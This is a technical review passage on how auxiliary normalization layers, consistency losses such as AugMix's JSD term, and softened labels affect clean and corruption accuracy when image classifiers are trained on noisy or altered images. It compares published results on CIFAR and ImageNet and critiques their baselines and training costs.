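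| Images in the main branch | Affinity (points) | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Flips | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Flips and crops | −2.7 | +0.1 |
| Cutout, with flips and crops | −16.1 | +0.5 |
| AugMix | −12.7 | +0.3 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.2$ | −25.7 | −0.3 |
| RandAugment | −25.0 | 0.0 |

Unaltered images did worst, though they should have done best if the main layers served only to match the statistics of the test images. Merchant and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the main branch sees the same 50,000 images in each of 200 epochs and can memorize them. They did not test this explanation, but randomly mirroring the images removed the whole accuracy loss, which supports it.

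AdvProp's three-set variant sent images without AutoAugment through its main normalization layers and lost no clean accuracy. It probably still cropped and flipped them, as ImageNet recipes nearly always do, so the two results needn't conflict. In practice, images sent through the main layers should get the usual flips and crops, and "clean" images in this literature have generally had them too.

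Cutout gave the best result even though its images are far from the test images as measured by affinity. Merchant and colleagues therefore used Cutout in the main branch and RandAugment in the auxiliary branch, a combination they called Weak Augment. Compared with RandAugment alone, Weak Augment raised the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78.3% to 79.2% and a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.6% to 77.9%.

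RandAugment had already raised the small network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.8% with flips and crops alone to 95.8%, so these gains don't show that auxiliary layers repair a loss. Even the lowest accuracy in the table, about 94.2%, is above the result for flips and crops alone.

### Extra images, statistics and learned parameters

Weak Augment doubles the number of images per batch, adds milder images, separates the normalization statistics, and separates the scales and shifts. A series of control runs, all using the small network on CIFAR-10, added these changes one at a time.

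| Images in each step | Normalization layers | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One RandAugment copy | One set | 95.8 |
| Two RandAugment copies | One set | 95.8 |
| Two RandAugment copies | Two sets | 95.8 |
| One RandAugment copy, one Cutout copy | One set | 96.1 |
| One RandAugment copy, one Cutout copy | Separate statistics, shared scale and shift | 96.1 |
| One RandAugment copy, one Cutout copy | Two sets | 96.3 |

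The extra copy of the batch did not raise accuracy, and neither did a second set of layers when both sets received the same kind of image. Adding Cutout images raised accuracy by 0.3 points with one ordinary set of layers. Separating only the statistics had no further effect, but separating the scale and shift as well added another 0.2 points.

The same paper reports an uncertainty of 0.1 points for the final figure, so a 0.2-point difference between averages of ten runs is probably real but barely larger than the noise. The paper also gives two conflicting flips-and-crops baselines (93.8% and 94.9%), but this doesn't affect the comparisons above, which all start from RandAugment.

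The CIFAR-10 runs didn't include shared statistics with separate scales and shifts, the combination that recovered as much clean accuracy as two full sets of layers in the adversarial experiments described earlier. It's therefore unclear from these runs whether separate scales and shifts are enough on their own or help only together with separate statistics. Separate statistics alone weren't enough, at least for RandAugment and Cutout images.

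### Noise in the auxiliary branch

Merchant and colleagues also kept Cutout in the main branch and put other kinds of altered images in the auxiliary one. Of these, Gaussian noise is the closest to corruption-style augmentation.

| Auxiliary images | Alone, one set of layers (%) | With Cutout in the main branch, two sets (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 93.2 | 95.2 | +2.0 |
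| Adversarial noise | 94.7 | 95.2 | +0.5 |
| AugMix | 94.8 | 95.7 | +0.9 |
| RandAugment | 95.8 | 96.3 | +0.5 |

Accuracy rose the most with noise, from 0.6 points below the flips-and-crops baseline of 93.8% to 1.4 points above it. But half of the images in the second column are Cutout images, and Cutout alone gives 94.9%, only 0.3 points less than the network with noise in its auxiliary branch.

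The noise experiment also lacks the most useful control from the RandAugment series, a network trained on Cutout and noisy images with one set of layers, so it can't show how much of the two points came from the layers. Mixing in Cutout images accounted for more than half of the RandAugment gain. The share from Cutout images could be higher for noise, because a network that sees only noisy images has more to gain from clean detail. Or the layers could matter more, because noisy and clean photographs differ more in the fine detail that the two branches need to treat differently.

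The experiment shows that noisy training images needn't lower clean accuracy. The loss on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the main branch received milder images and only the auxiliary branch received noisy ones.

### Waves in the auxiliary branch

Vaish and colleagues (2024) tested auxiliary normalization layers in a ResNet-18 on four datasets, using images with added waves. They compared a plain network with one that sent the altered images through its main normalization layers and one that sent them through auxiliary layers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then corruption accuracy.

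| Dataset | No waves (%) | Waves, main layers (%) | Waves, auxiliary layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 / 73.67 | 92.36 / 83.25 | 94.69 / 88.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.27 / 48.30 | 72.34 / 58.70 | 77.91 / 62.53 |
| TinyImageNet | 61.64 / 23.91 | 59.04 / 28.87 | 62.52 / 33.35 |
| ImageNet | 68.9 / 32.9 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 68.2 / 35.9 |

Auxiliary normalization layers reduced the clean-accuracy cost from 5.93 points to 0.36 on CIFAR-100 and from 2.2 to 0.7 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a 1.79-point cost became a 0.54-point gain. Accuracy on corrupted images was also 2.6 to 5 points higher than for the network that used its main normalization layers for images with added waves.

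The TinyImageNet gain is doubtful. The auxiliary network is 0.88 points more accurate than a plain ResNet-18 that scores 61.64%, but a second table gives the plain network 63.56%, which puts the auxiliary network 1.04 points behind. The lower baseline matches, to two decimal places in both clean and corruption accuracy, the result in *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) for a plain network trained for 200 epochs. Vaish and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, so they probably copied the baseline from *AugMax*.

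The last two columns also differ in more than the auxiliary layers. The network in the middle column appears to have trained only on altered images, since it needs one pass per image where the auxiliary version needs two. The auxiliary network trained on ordinary and altered images in equal shares, and it contained instance normalization, which the plain ResNet-18 lacks. The drop of 5.93 points on CIFAR-100 measures the effect of training only on wave-altered images, and an equal mix of clean and altered images would probably have recovered much of it even with ordinary layers.

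Vaish and colleagues also trained a compact convolutional transformer, which uses layer normalization and has no running statistics. They used no auxiliary layers and averaged the losses on ordinary and wave-altered images. Clean accuracy changed from 95.67% to 95.94% on CIFAR-10, from 78.37% to 77.47% on CIFAR-100, and from 76.4% to 76.9% on ImageNet. These changes are about as small as those of the ResNet-18 with auxiliary layers. The transformer differs in many other ways, including its use of two further augmentations that blend pairs of images, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much auxiliary layers recover. Still, equal mixing kept the drop in clean accuracy under one point without auxiliary normalization.

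Vaish and colleagues also compared the learned scales and shifts in the two branches of a ResNet-50. The values differed most in the early layers and grew more alike with depth. One would expect this, because early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and stripes, which a wave affects most. A network might therefore need auxiliary layers only in its first few blocks, but Vaish and colleagues didn't test this.

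### Adding instance normalization

The instance normalization came from AugMax. AugMax picks its operations at random, as AugMix does, but instead of blending the results in random proportions, it adjusts the proportions to raise the network's loss. It makes up to five adjustments per image on ImageNet and up to ten on the other datasets, stopping once the network misclassifies the image.

Wang and colleagues found that these images varied too much from one another for ordinary normalization layers. Their replacement splits each layer's channels into two halves. One half goes through instance normalization, which removes differences in contrast and overall style between individual images. The other half goes through a pair of BN layers, one for clean images and one for altered ones. The layer then rejoins the halves.

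Instance normalization brought the statistics for clean and AugMax images closer together, as intended. In three layers of a 40-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, the running variances for AugMax images were 27% to 30% larger than those for clean images when the network had only the pair of BN layers, and 11% to 16% larger when half the channels used instance normalization.

The effect on accuracy is less clear, because the ablation of the layers covers only corrupted images. For AugMix, averaged over three runs:

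| Normalization | CIFAR-10-C (%) | CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One set of BN layers | 89.01 | 64.56 |
| Two sets of BN layers | 89.11 | 64.07 |
| Two sets, with instance normalization | 89.74 | 65.02 |

A second set of batch normalization (BN) layers on its own made no measurable difference to corruption accuracy. Adding instance normalization raised it by 0.73 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.46 on CIFAR-100-C compared with a single set of BN layers. The CIFAR-10-C gain is about twice the standard deviation across three runs (0.35), while the CIFAR-100-C gain is smaller than its standard deviation (0.58). The study has no matching figures for clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra layers protect it.

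Clean accuracy held up on the small datasets but fell on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 scored 77.99% with ordinary training, 78.23% with AugMix, and 78.69% with AugMax and the new layers. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 69.83% with ordinary training, 68.06% with AugMix and 67.62% with AugMax, while corruption accuracy was 30.91%, 34.58% and 35.01%. Even with its auxiliary layers, AugMax lost 2.21 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet and gained 4.1 points of corruption accuracy. Combined with DeepAugment, it reached 64.43% clean accuracy, 5.40 points below ordinary training. AugMix and AugMax also use a heavily weighted consistency loss, which may be responsible for part of the drop.

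### Separate statistics with a shared scale and shift

*Auxiliary Training* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports a large benefit from the kind of split that made no difference in Merchant and colleagues' runs. Its selective batch normalization standardizes clean images and each type of corrupted image with separate means and variances. All groups share one scale and shift, and only clean images update the running statistics used at test time.

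The selective layers are one part of a larger training method. Each batch contains clean images and copies with noise, blur, rotation, or changed contrast and brightness. The network's shared body feeds a primary classifier for clean images and a separate auxiliary classifier for each corruption. Another loss pulls the predictions of the auxiliary and primary classifiers together. At the end of training, a penalty makes the classifiers' weights nearly identical, so the auxiliary classifiers can be discarded.

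On CIFAR-10, just adding the corrupted images to the training set lowered clean accuracy by 1.22 points for a ResNet-18 (from 94.75% to 93.53%), 1.56 points for a wide ResNet-50 and 1.87 points for a ResNeXt-50. The full recipe raised accuracy above ordinary training for all three networks, by 1.27, 1.07 and 0.75 points respectively. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 69.21% to 69.94% for a ResNet-18 and from 73.17% to 74.14% for a ResNet-34. Plain corruption augmentation was not tested on ImageNet, so the size of the loss that the recipe avoided there is unknown.

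To see which parts mattered, the same study removed them one at a time from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

| Version | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.09 |
| Full recipe | 79.47 |
| Without selective batch normalization | 76.37 |
| Without the loss that aligns predictions | 78.44 |
| Without the attention modules in the auxiliary classifiers | 77.50 |
| Without merging the classifiers | 78.32 |

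Removing selective batch normalization lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, more than any other removal, and was the only removal that left the network less accurate than ordinary training. The corruption error hardly changed (69.52 instead of 69.34), so the split statistics protected clean accuracy specifically. The figures don't include the spread across repeated runs, but 3.1 points is 310 test images, too large a difference to be explained by the choice of test images.

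Separate statistics helped here but not in Merchant and colleagues' runs, probably in part because noise and blur shift activations more than Cutout does. The makeup of the batches may explain more of the difference. If each batch contains one clean copy and four corrupted copies of every image, corrupted images supply 80% of the statistics of an ordinary BN layer. Their classification losses have a weight of only 0.05 each, though, so they make up about a sixth of the total classification loss. An ordinary layer would then normalize mainly for the corrupted images, even though the network learns mainly from the clean ones.

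In the earlier invented channel, clean activations have mean 0 and variance 1, and altered ones have mean 2 and variance 4. When the batch is half clean and half altered, normalization turns a clean activation of 0 into −0.53. When 80% of the images are altered, the blended mean is 1.6 and the variance about 4.0, so the same 0 becomes −0.80, and the clean activations have only half their original spread. The weights can adapt to that, but the statistics used to normalize the clean images now depend heavily on which altered images are in the batch. Separate statistics may therefore be most useful when altered images outnumber clean ones in the batch but count for little in the loss.

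The recipe's gains in corruption accuracy are harder to compare with others, because noise, blur, contrast and brightness are all among the test corruptions.

### Which branch to use at test time

Discarding the auxiliary layers gives the best clean accuracy but can lose some of the robustness gained from the altered images. On the smallest EfficientNet, AdvProp's main branch classified 77.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly and its auxiliary branch 73.7%. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* treats this gap as a measure of how much clean and adversarial images differ. The branches also have different scales and shifts, so the gap reflects what each branch learned as well as the images' statistics.

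Merchant and colleagues found that the main branch of Weak Augment was less robust on CIFAR-10-C than a network trained with RandAugment alone. Converted from their corruption errors, the small network's corruption accuracy was 72.3% with flips and crops, 84.1% with RandAugment alone, and 80.9% for the main branch. For a network five times as wide, it was 86.8% with RandAugment alone and 82.9% for the main branch. The main branch therefore kept most of the gain over ordinary training, but it lost between three and four points of corruption accuracy while gaining half a point or less of clean accuracy. On ImageNet-C, however, the main branch was more robust, with a ResNet-50 mCE of 69.2 compared with 70.8 for RandAugment alone. The reason for the difference is unclear.

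Waves are a similar exception. Vaish and colleagues' networks, tested with their main branches, were more robust than networks trained on waves through their main layers. Their auxiliary networks also had instance normalization, which may have helped on corrupted images.

Frequency tests help explain the trade-off on CIFAR-10. Merchant and colleagues added strong single-frequency waves to test images and found the main branch very sensitive to high frequencies and the auxiliary branch much less so. They also removed high frequencies from 500 test images in steps. A network trained on RandAugment needed fewer high frequencies to reach its best accuracy than a network trained without augmentation, and Weak Augment fell in between. They suggest that Weak Augment's extra clean accuracy may come from better use of fine detail, which networks trained on noise learn to ignore.

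One can use both branches by averaging their predicted probabilities:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{aux}}$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the main branch, and $\lambda = 1$ uses only the auxiliary branch. On CIFAR-10, averaging the two equally recovered much of the lost robustness and kept the gain in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, it improved clean accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered the mCE by 2.4.

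Averaging doubles the computation per test image because each image passes through the network twice, but it barely increases the memory needed for weights. Some of the improvement may come simply from averaging two sets of predictions. Saikia and colleagues saw clean accuracy rise when they averaged two separately trained networks, and the two branches make partly different mistakes. A fair test would compare the average with another method that uses two passes per image, but Merchant and colleagues don't include that comparison. As future work, they propose training the network to match the average in a single pass.

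The choice depends on the images the deployed classifier will receive. If nearly all of them are ordinary photographs, the main branch is sufficient. The second pass is justified for a camera that often operates in fog or poor light, if the hardware can handle the extra computation. Using the auxiliary branch alone makes sense only if most images are degraded.

### What the extra layers cost in training

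The layers themselves are cheap. The second batch costs much more, and adversarial images cost more again, because each attack step needs its own pass through the network. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, count one forward and backward pass per image as a unit. For a dataset of $N$ images and an attack of $K$ steps, one epoch costs

$$N + KN + N = (K+2)N$$

The three terms are the clean images, the attack and the altered images. An AdvProp epoch with the usual five attack steps takes seven times as much computation as an ordinary epoch, and one with a single attack step takes three times as much. Noise, waves and style transfer with precomputed images need no attack, so $K$ is 0 and the factor is two. Vaish and colleagues report the same factor for waves, with 1.62 times the memory. They report eight times the arithmetic for AugMax, which follows from its five attack steps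 and three versions of each image.

Measured training time can increase much less than these counts. Wang and colleagues timed a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with one graphics card. An epoch took 2,669 seconds with ordinary training, 3,622 with AugMix, 5,264 with AugMax and 37,162 with standard adversarial training. AugMix needs three passes per image but took only 1.36 times as long as ordinary training, which probably spent much of its time loading images on that machine. AugMax took only about twice as long as ordinary training, partly because it stops each attack as soon as it succeeds.

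Extra computation matters for judging the gains, because a reader might prefer to spend it on longer ordinary training. Mei and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet within a fixed budget:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 105 epochs | 76.2 | 1 |
| AdvProp, five attack steps | 77.0 | 7 |
| AdvProp, five steps, cut to 15 epochs | 66.8 | 1 |
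| AdvProp, one step | 77.5 | 3 |
| AdvProp, one step, cut to 35 epochs | 73.9 | 1 |
| Fast AdvProp | 76.5 | 1 |

With equal training compute, the original AdvProp was 2.3 to 9.4 points less accurate than ordinary training. Fast AdvProp avoids the extra compute by altering only a small part of each batch, instead of adding an altered copy of the whole batch, and by reusing the attack's gradients to update the weights. It gained 0.3 points over ordinary training with no extra compute. An intermediate version, which altered 20% of the images and used a one-step attack, reached 76.6% accuracy with 1.2 times the compute.

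If a share $p$ of the images goes through the attack and the rest stays clean, the compute needed without reused gradients is $(1 + pK)N$, which equals $N$ when $K = 0$. Splitting each batch between the branches, instead of copying it, would let a network train on noise or waves with auxiliary layers using the same compute as ordinary training. However, the auxiliary layers would compute their batch statistics from fewer images, and each epoch would include fewer clean images. Merchant and colleagues found that a second RandAugment copy of each batch added nothing on CIFAR-10, so removing the copy may do little harm there. Halving the number of clean images could do more harm on ImageNet, where small networks already struggle to fit altered images.

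## Do consistency losses and softened labels reduce the cost?

Unlike auxiliary layers, consistency losses and softened labels don't change the network, only what it has to predict for an altered image. A consistency loss tends to raise clean accuracy in networks that overfit, such as those trained on small datasets or vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone. It can lower clean accuracy by several points in a small convolutional network that already struggles to fit ImageNet. Softened labels have helped with heavy cropping but have recovered almost none of the clean accuracy lost by training on noisy images.

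### How AugMix works

AugMix is the best-known method that relies on a consistency loss. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AUGMIX*, start from an ordinary cropped and flipped picture $x$ and make an altered version in four steps:

1. Pick one, two or three operations at random, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (which reduces the number of colour levels), and apply them one after another at random strengths. The sequence is called a chain.
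2. Build two more chains in the same way, each starting from $x$.
3. Draw three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that sum to one, and average the three results pixel by pixel.
4. Draw a random share $m$ between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original picture:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

If the chains turn a pixel with value 0.6 into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.56. With $m = 0.5$, the final value is 0.58. Every value of $m$ is equally likely, so the original supplies half of the blend on average and at least 90% of it in one image out of ten. This explains why Yoo and Yoon found so many AugMix images close to their originals. A single long chain can make an image unrecognizable, and blending limits how much the image changes.

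Hendrycks and colleagues left out noise, blur, contrast, brightness and other operations that overlap with the test corruptions, but the loss works with any kind of altered image. For each training picture they make two altered versions and run all three through the network:

$$L = -\log p_{\text{orig}}(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{orig}},\, p_{\text{augmix1}},\, p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

The cross-entropy loss applies only to the clean image, so the altered images affect training only through the consistency penalty. Two altered versions worked better than one, and a third added little.

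### A worked example of the loss

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture, 0.6 on the first altered version and 0.3 on the second. The mean prediction is (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergences of the three predictions from this mean are 0.226, 0 and 0.184, so the JSD is their average, 0.137. With the usual ImageNet weight of $\lambda = 12$, the penalty is 1.64. The clean cross-entropy is 0.105, so the penalty makes up 94% of the total loss of 1.75.

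Training can reduce that total in two ways. If the network learns to give the correct class 0.9 on all three versions, the penalty disappears and the loss falls to 0.105. If it can't learn the altered versions, it can still cut the loss by lowering its confidence on the clean one. Dropping the clean prediction from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the cross-entropy to 0.51 but reduces the weighted penalty to 0.49, for a total of 1.00.

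A less confident prediction is still correct as long as the right class has the highest probability. Clean accuracy falls on images where the right class leads by a small margin, and in networks that use much of their capacity to make predictions agree across versions of an image. The consistency penalty should therefore reduce clean accuracy most in small networks, short training runs and datasets that are hard to fit.

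### AugMix's own results

Hendrycks and colleagues report no loss of clean accuracy from AugMix on ImageNet, and a much smaller loss from stylized images when they add AugMix. These are their results for ResNet-50:

| Training on ImageNet | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean-accuracy cost | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | | 80.6 |
| AutoAugment, without operations that overlap the test | 77.2 | −1.1 | 72.7 |
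| AugMix | 77.6 | −1.5 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 72.8 | 3.3 | 73.3 |
| AugMix and stylized images | 74.8 | 1.3 | 64.9 |

The AugMix and AutoAugment networks trained for 180 epochs, while the ordinary network followed a standard schedule, which is usually 90. AutoAugment gained 1.1 points of clean accuracy without any consistency loss, so the longer schedule and the varied images probably account for most of AugMix's 1.5-point gain. The ordinary network's mCE of 80.6 is about four points worse than the 76.7 that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error. This weaker baseline makes the improvement in robustness look larger.

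On CIFAR-10, the average clean error of four networks fell from 5.4% to 5.1%, a difference of 30 test images. One network's clean error rose by 0.4 points and another's fell by 0.9. The average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% to 12.5%.

To find out what the JSD term contributes, Hendrycks and colleagues removed it from a 40-layer WideResNet:

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
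|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| One random chain, no JSD | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, with JSD | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains, no JSD | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Blended chains, with JSD (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

The JSD consistency loss reduced corruption error by 1.9 to 3.9 points, but most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the varied and blended images. The ablation covers only corrupted images, so it doesn't show how the loss affects clean accuracy.

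### Later experiments with and without the JSD term

Vaish and colleagues compared the JSD loss with plain cross-entropy more directly. They trained networks with each loss on AugMix images and their own wave-altered images, passing the wave-altered images through auxiliary layers. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then corruption accuracy.

| Dataset and network | No AugMix, no waves (%) | AugMix and waves, with JSD (%) | AugMix and waves, without JSD (%) |
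|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.15 / 73.67 | 95.24 / 89.96 | 95.44 / 89.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.27 / 48.30 | 78.99 / 65.96 | 77.80 / 66.69 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.56 / 25.86 | 64.34 / 38.52 | 62.51 / 38.67 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 68.9 / 32.9 | 65.0 / 36.8 | 68.1 / 41.1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.6 / 39.2 | 75.6 / 50.6 | 76.6 / 49.1 |

With the JSD loss, clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 points higher on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet it was 3.1 points lower for the ResNet-18 and 1.0 point lower for the ResNet-50. The ResNet-18 also lost 4.3 points of accuracy on corrupted images, while the ResNet-50 gained 1.5. The ResNet-18's losses on both clean and corrupted images suggest that it underfitted, because a trade-off between the two would have raised its accuracy on corrupted images.

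Both networks trained for 90 epochs with a weight of 12. ResNet-50 lost one point of clean accuracy, and the network with fewer layers and parameters lost three, which fits the worked example. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the three-point loss, but it could account for part of the one-point loss.

Training length probably matters as well. With AugMix and its JSD loss but no waves, Vaish and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 74.7%, 0.9 points below ordinary training, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' 180-epoch network gained 1.5 points. Vaish and colleagues attribute a weak result on corrupted images to their shorter schedule. Training the same network for 90 and for 180 epochs, with and without the JSD term, would test the effect of training length directly.

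The penalty's weight also varied, from 1 on CIFAR-100 to 10 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and 12 on ImageNet, so the gain on CIFAR-100 came with a penalty one twelfth as strong as the one on ImageNet. A heavy weight isn't always harmful, though. On TinyImageNet, AugMix without waves reached 62.95% clean accuracy with plain cross-entropy and 64.65% with a JSD weight of 10, while corruption accuracy hardly changed.

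Another difference between the two versions is that AugMix's loss applies the cross-entropy only to the clean image, while the plain version applies it to the altered images. The ResNet-18 may have lost some of its three points because it had fewer labelled views to learn from.

Other training details can matter about as much as the consistency penalty. Vaish and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet when trained with AugMix alone, and its corruption accuracy fell from 32.9% to 31.5%. Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with AugMix and the same JSD weight, but it lost less than half as much clean accuracy and became more robust.

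### Transformers gain more than convolutional networks

Vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture. A transformer has to learn mostly from data that a shifted cat is still a cat, so it overfits more easily on datasets of ImageNet's size. A penalty for inconsistent predictions should therefore help transformers more.

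Umakantha, Golestaneh and colleagues (2021), in *How to augment your ViTs?*, compared a ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size, ViT-Small, after 100 epochs on ImageNet. They trained each network with several augmentations, with and without AugMix's JSD loss at a weight of 12. The loss raised the transformer's clean accuracy with every augmentation, including ordinary random crops. It also raised corruption accuracy by close to five points in many cases. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose with some augmentations and fell with others.

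They also tested StyleAug, which transfers the style of another photograph in the same batch instead of a painting. It then blends the restyled picture with the original in roughly equal parts, so some of the original texture stays visible. With the JSD loss, StyleAug gave the transformer the best clean accuracy of all the augmentations, ahead of random crops and RandAugment. A corruption-style augmentation thus raised clean accuracy on full ImageNet instead of lowering it. The blending, the choice of styles and the consistency loss may all have contributed, but these results don't separate their effects. AugMix and RandAugment worked best for the ResNet-50.

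The comparison favors the JSD loss because training with it used three versions of each picture instead of one, and smaller batches. The transformer saw 150 pictures per batch instead of 400, so the same 100 epochs included about 2.7 times as many weight updates. A control with three altered copies per picture and plain cross-entropy would show how much of the gain came from the extra computation. The ResNet-50 also received more images and more updates but did not consistently improve, so the JSD penalty probably helps transformers specifically.

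Vaish and colleagues' compact transformer provides weak support. Trained on AugMix images with plain cross-entropy, it lost 0.57 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.58 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on ImageNet. They did not also train it on AugMix images with the JSD loss, so we don't know whether that penalty would have recovered the lost accuracy.

### When does consistency training use data better?

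Extra images and extra updates confound many of these comparisons. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compared two ways of using the same augmented images, first in theory and then in experiments with equal training. Plain augmentation adds the altered images to the training set with their original labels. Consistency training uses labels only for the original images and penalizes the model for responding differently to the altered versions.

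Their simplest result concerns linear regression with $N$ training examples and $d$ features. The correct answers contain random errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the augmentation changes $d_{\text{aug}}$ of the feature directions without changing the true answer. If the penalty is strong enough to force identical predictions, the expected excess errors are

$$\text{consistency: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{plain: } \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad 0 \le d' \le d_{\text{aug}}$$

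With 30 features, 50 examples, $\sigma = 1$ and 25 altered directions, consistency training has an excess error of 0.10. The excess error of plain augmentation is between 0.10 and 0.60, depending on the augmentation.

An example with one irrelevant feature shows where $d'$ comes from. Suppose the feature has the value 1 and the recorded answer is also 1, by chance. The correct coefficient is 0 because the feature is irrelevant. If the augmentation flips the feature's sign, plain training has to fit the answer 1 at both 1 and −1, and the best coefficient is 0. If the augmentation doubles the feature, plain training has to fit 1 at both 1 and 2, and the best coefficient is 0.6, so the model has learned a random error. Consistency training gives 0 in both cases, since any other coefficient would make the predictions for the original and altered examples differ.

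This advantage assumes that the alteration leaves the true label unchanged, which is not the case when noise hides the markings of a dog breed. Yang and colleagues show that consistency training can still do better in such cases, because it never assigns the original label to the altered image. With the best penalty weight, its excess error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, while plain augmentation remains biased.

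Take a single feature of variance 1 whose value is the true answer, so the correct coefficient is 1. The augmentation adds independent noise of variance 1 to the feature but keeps the old answer. With unlimited data and equal numbers of original and altered examples, plain augmentation settles at a coefficient of 2/3. Consistency training, in the form that Yang and colleagues use, settles at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda/2}$$

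This gives 0.95 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 2/3 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.14 for $\lambda = 12$. Plain augmentation is thus equivalent to one fixed setting of the penalty, and consistency training does better or worse than plain augmentation depending on $\lambda$. These values of $\lambda$ aren't comparable with AugMix's, but the example shows why a heavy penalty can reduce clean accuracy more than plain augmentation does when images lose the content that their labels describe.

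The experiments show the same sensitivity to the penalty weight. Yang and colleagues trained a small WideResNet on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, a fifth of the usual training set, with seven RandAugment versions of each image, and averaged five runs. Accuracy was 69.40% with plain augmentation. With consistency training, it was 68.63% at a penalty weight of 1, 70.56% at 5, 70.52% at 10 and 68.65% at 20. The best weight gained just over one point, while weights of 1 and 20 each lost about three-quarters of a point.

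The gain was larger when there were fewer altered images. With a single altered version per picture, consistency training scored 70.06% and plain augmentation 67.92%. With fifteen versions the gap narrowed to one point. Yang and colleagues then varied how many random operations they applied to each image in sequence, keeping the penalty weight at 10:

| Operations per image | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
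| Plain augmentation (%) | 68.56 | 69.32 | 69.97 | 69.66 |
| Consistency training (%) | 70.66 | 70.65 | 70.01 | 68.95 |

After ten augmentation operations many pictures are hard to recognize, and consistency training was the less accurate of the two methods. Yang and colleagues attribute this to forcing the model's predictions for the original and augmented images to agree even when augmentation has changed the label. In their theory, consistency training has the advantage in that situation, but only with the best penalty weight. They did not retune the weight for the stronger augmentation.

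Without any augmentation penalty or augmented labels, the same network scored 62.82%. Both methods raised clean accuracy by several points, and the experiment shows which helps more when labelled data are scarce. It doesn't test whether consistency training reduces a loss of clean accuracy, such as the one on ImageNet.

The penalty needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled images, as robust self-training does. When Yang and colleagues added it to FixMatch, a method that learns from both labelled and unlabelled images, accuracy rose by about 3.5 points with 5,000 unlabelled images.

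### Softened labels

An alternative to a consistency loss is to soften the labels, which trains the model to make less confident predictions. Ordinary label smoothing moves a fixed share of each label, often 10%, evenly onto the other classes. Adaptive label smoothing moves a larger share when the image is altered more strongly. Liu and colleagues introduced this for random crops in 2023 as soft augmentation, and found that it allowed more aggressive crops without overfitting.

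Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, extended it to other alterations. One of their rules for the share $\alpha$ that moves away from the correct class is

$$\alpha(\phi) = \phi^k (1 - p_{\min})$$

where $\phi$ is the strength of the alteration from 0 to 1, $k$ sets the curvature and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest confidence allowed. For crops, $k$ is 2 and $p_{\min}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. On CIFAR-100, a crop that removes half of the picture has $\phi = 0.5$, so $\alpha = 0.25 \times 0.99$, or about 0.25, and the correct class keeps a probability of 0.75. Liu and colleagues based the curve on human accuracy with partly hidden objects, which stays high at first and then falls steeply.

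Siedel and colleagues tested three alterations on a WideResNet and averaged the results over five runs. Patch noise is strong Gaussian noise inside a randomly placed square. Their baseline used flips but no crops, so its accuracy is lower than that of the baselines in earlier comparisons.

| Clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips only | 93.92 | 73.87 | 58.83 |
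| Gaussian noise | 91.66 | 68.85 | 57.71 |
| Gaussian noise, softened labels | 91.84 | 68.70 | 56.87 |
| Patch noise | 94.32 | 73.71 | 58.34 |
| Patch noise, softened labels | 94.84 | 73.50 | 58.26 |
| Random crops | 95.09 | 76.58 | 60.62 |
| Random crops, softened labels | 95.99 | 78.01 | 62.06 |

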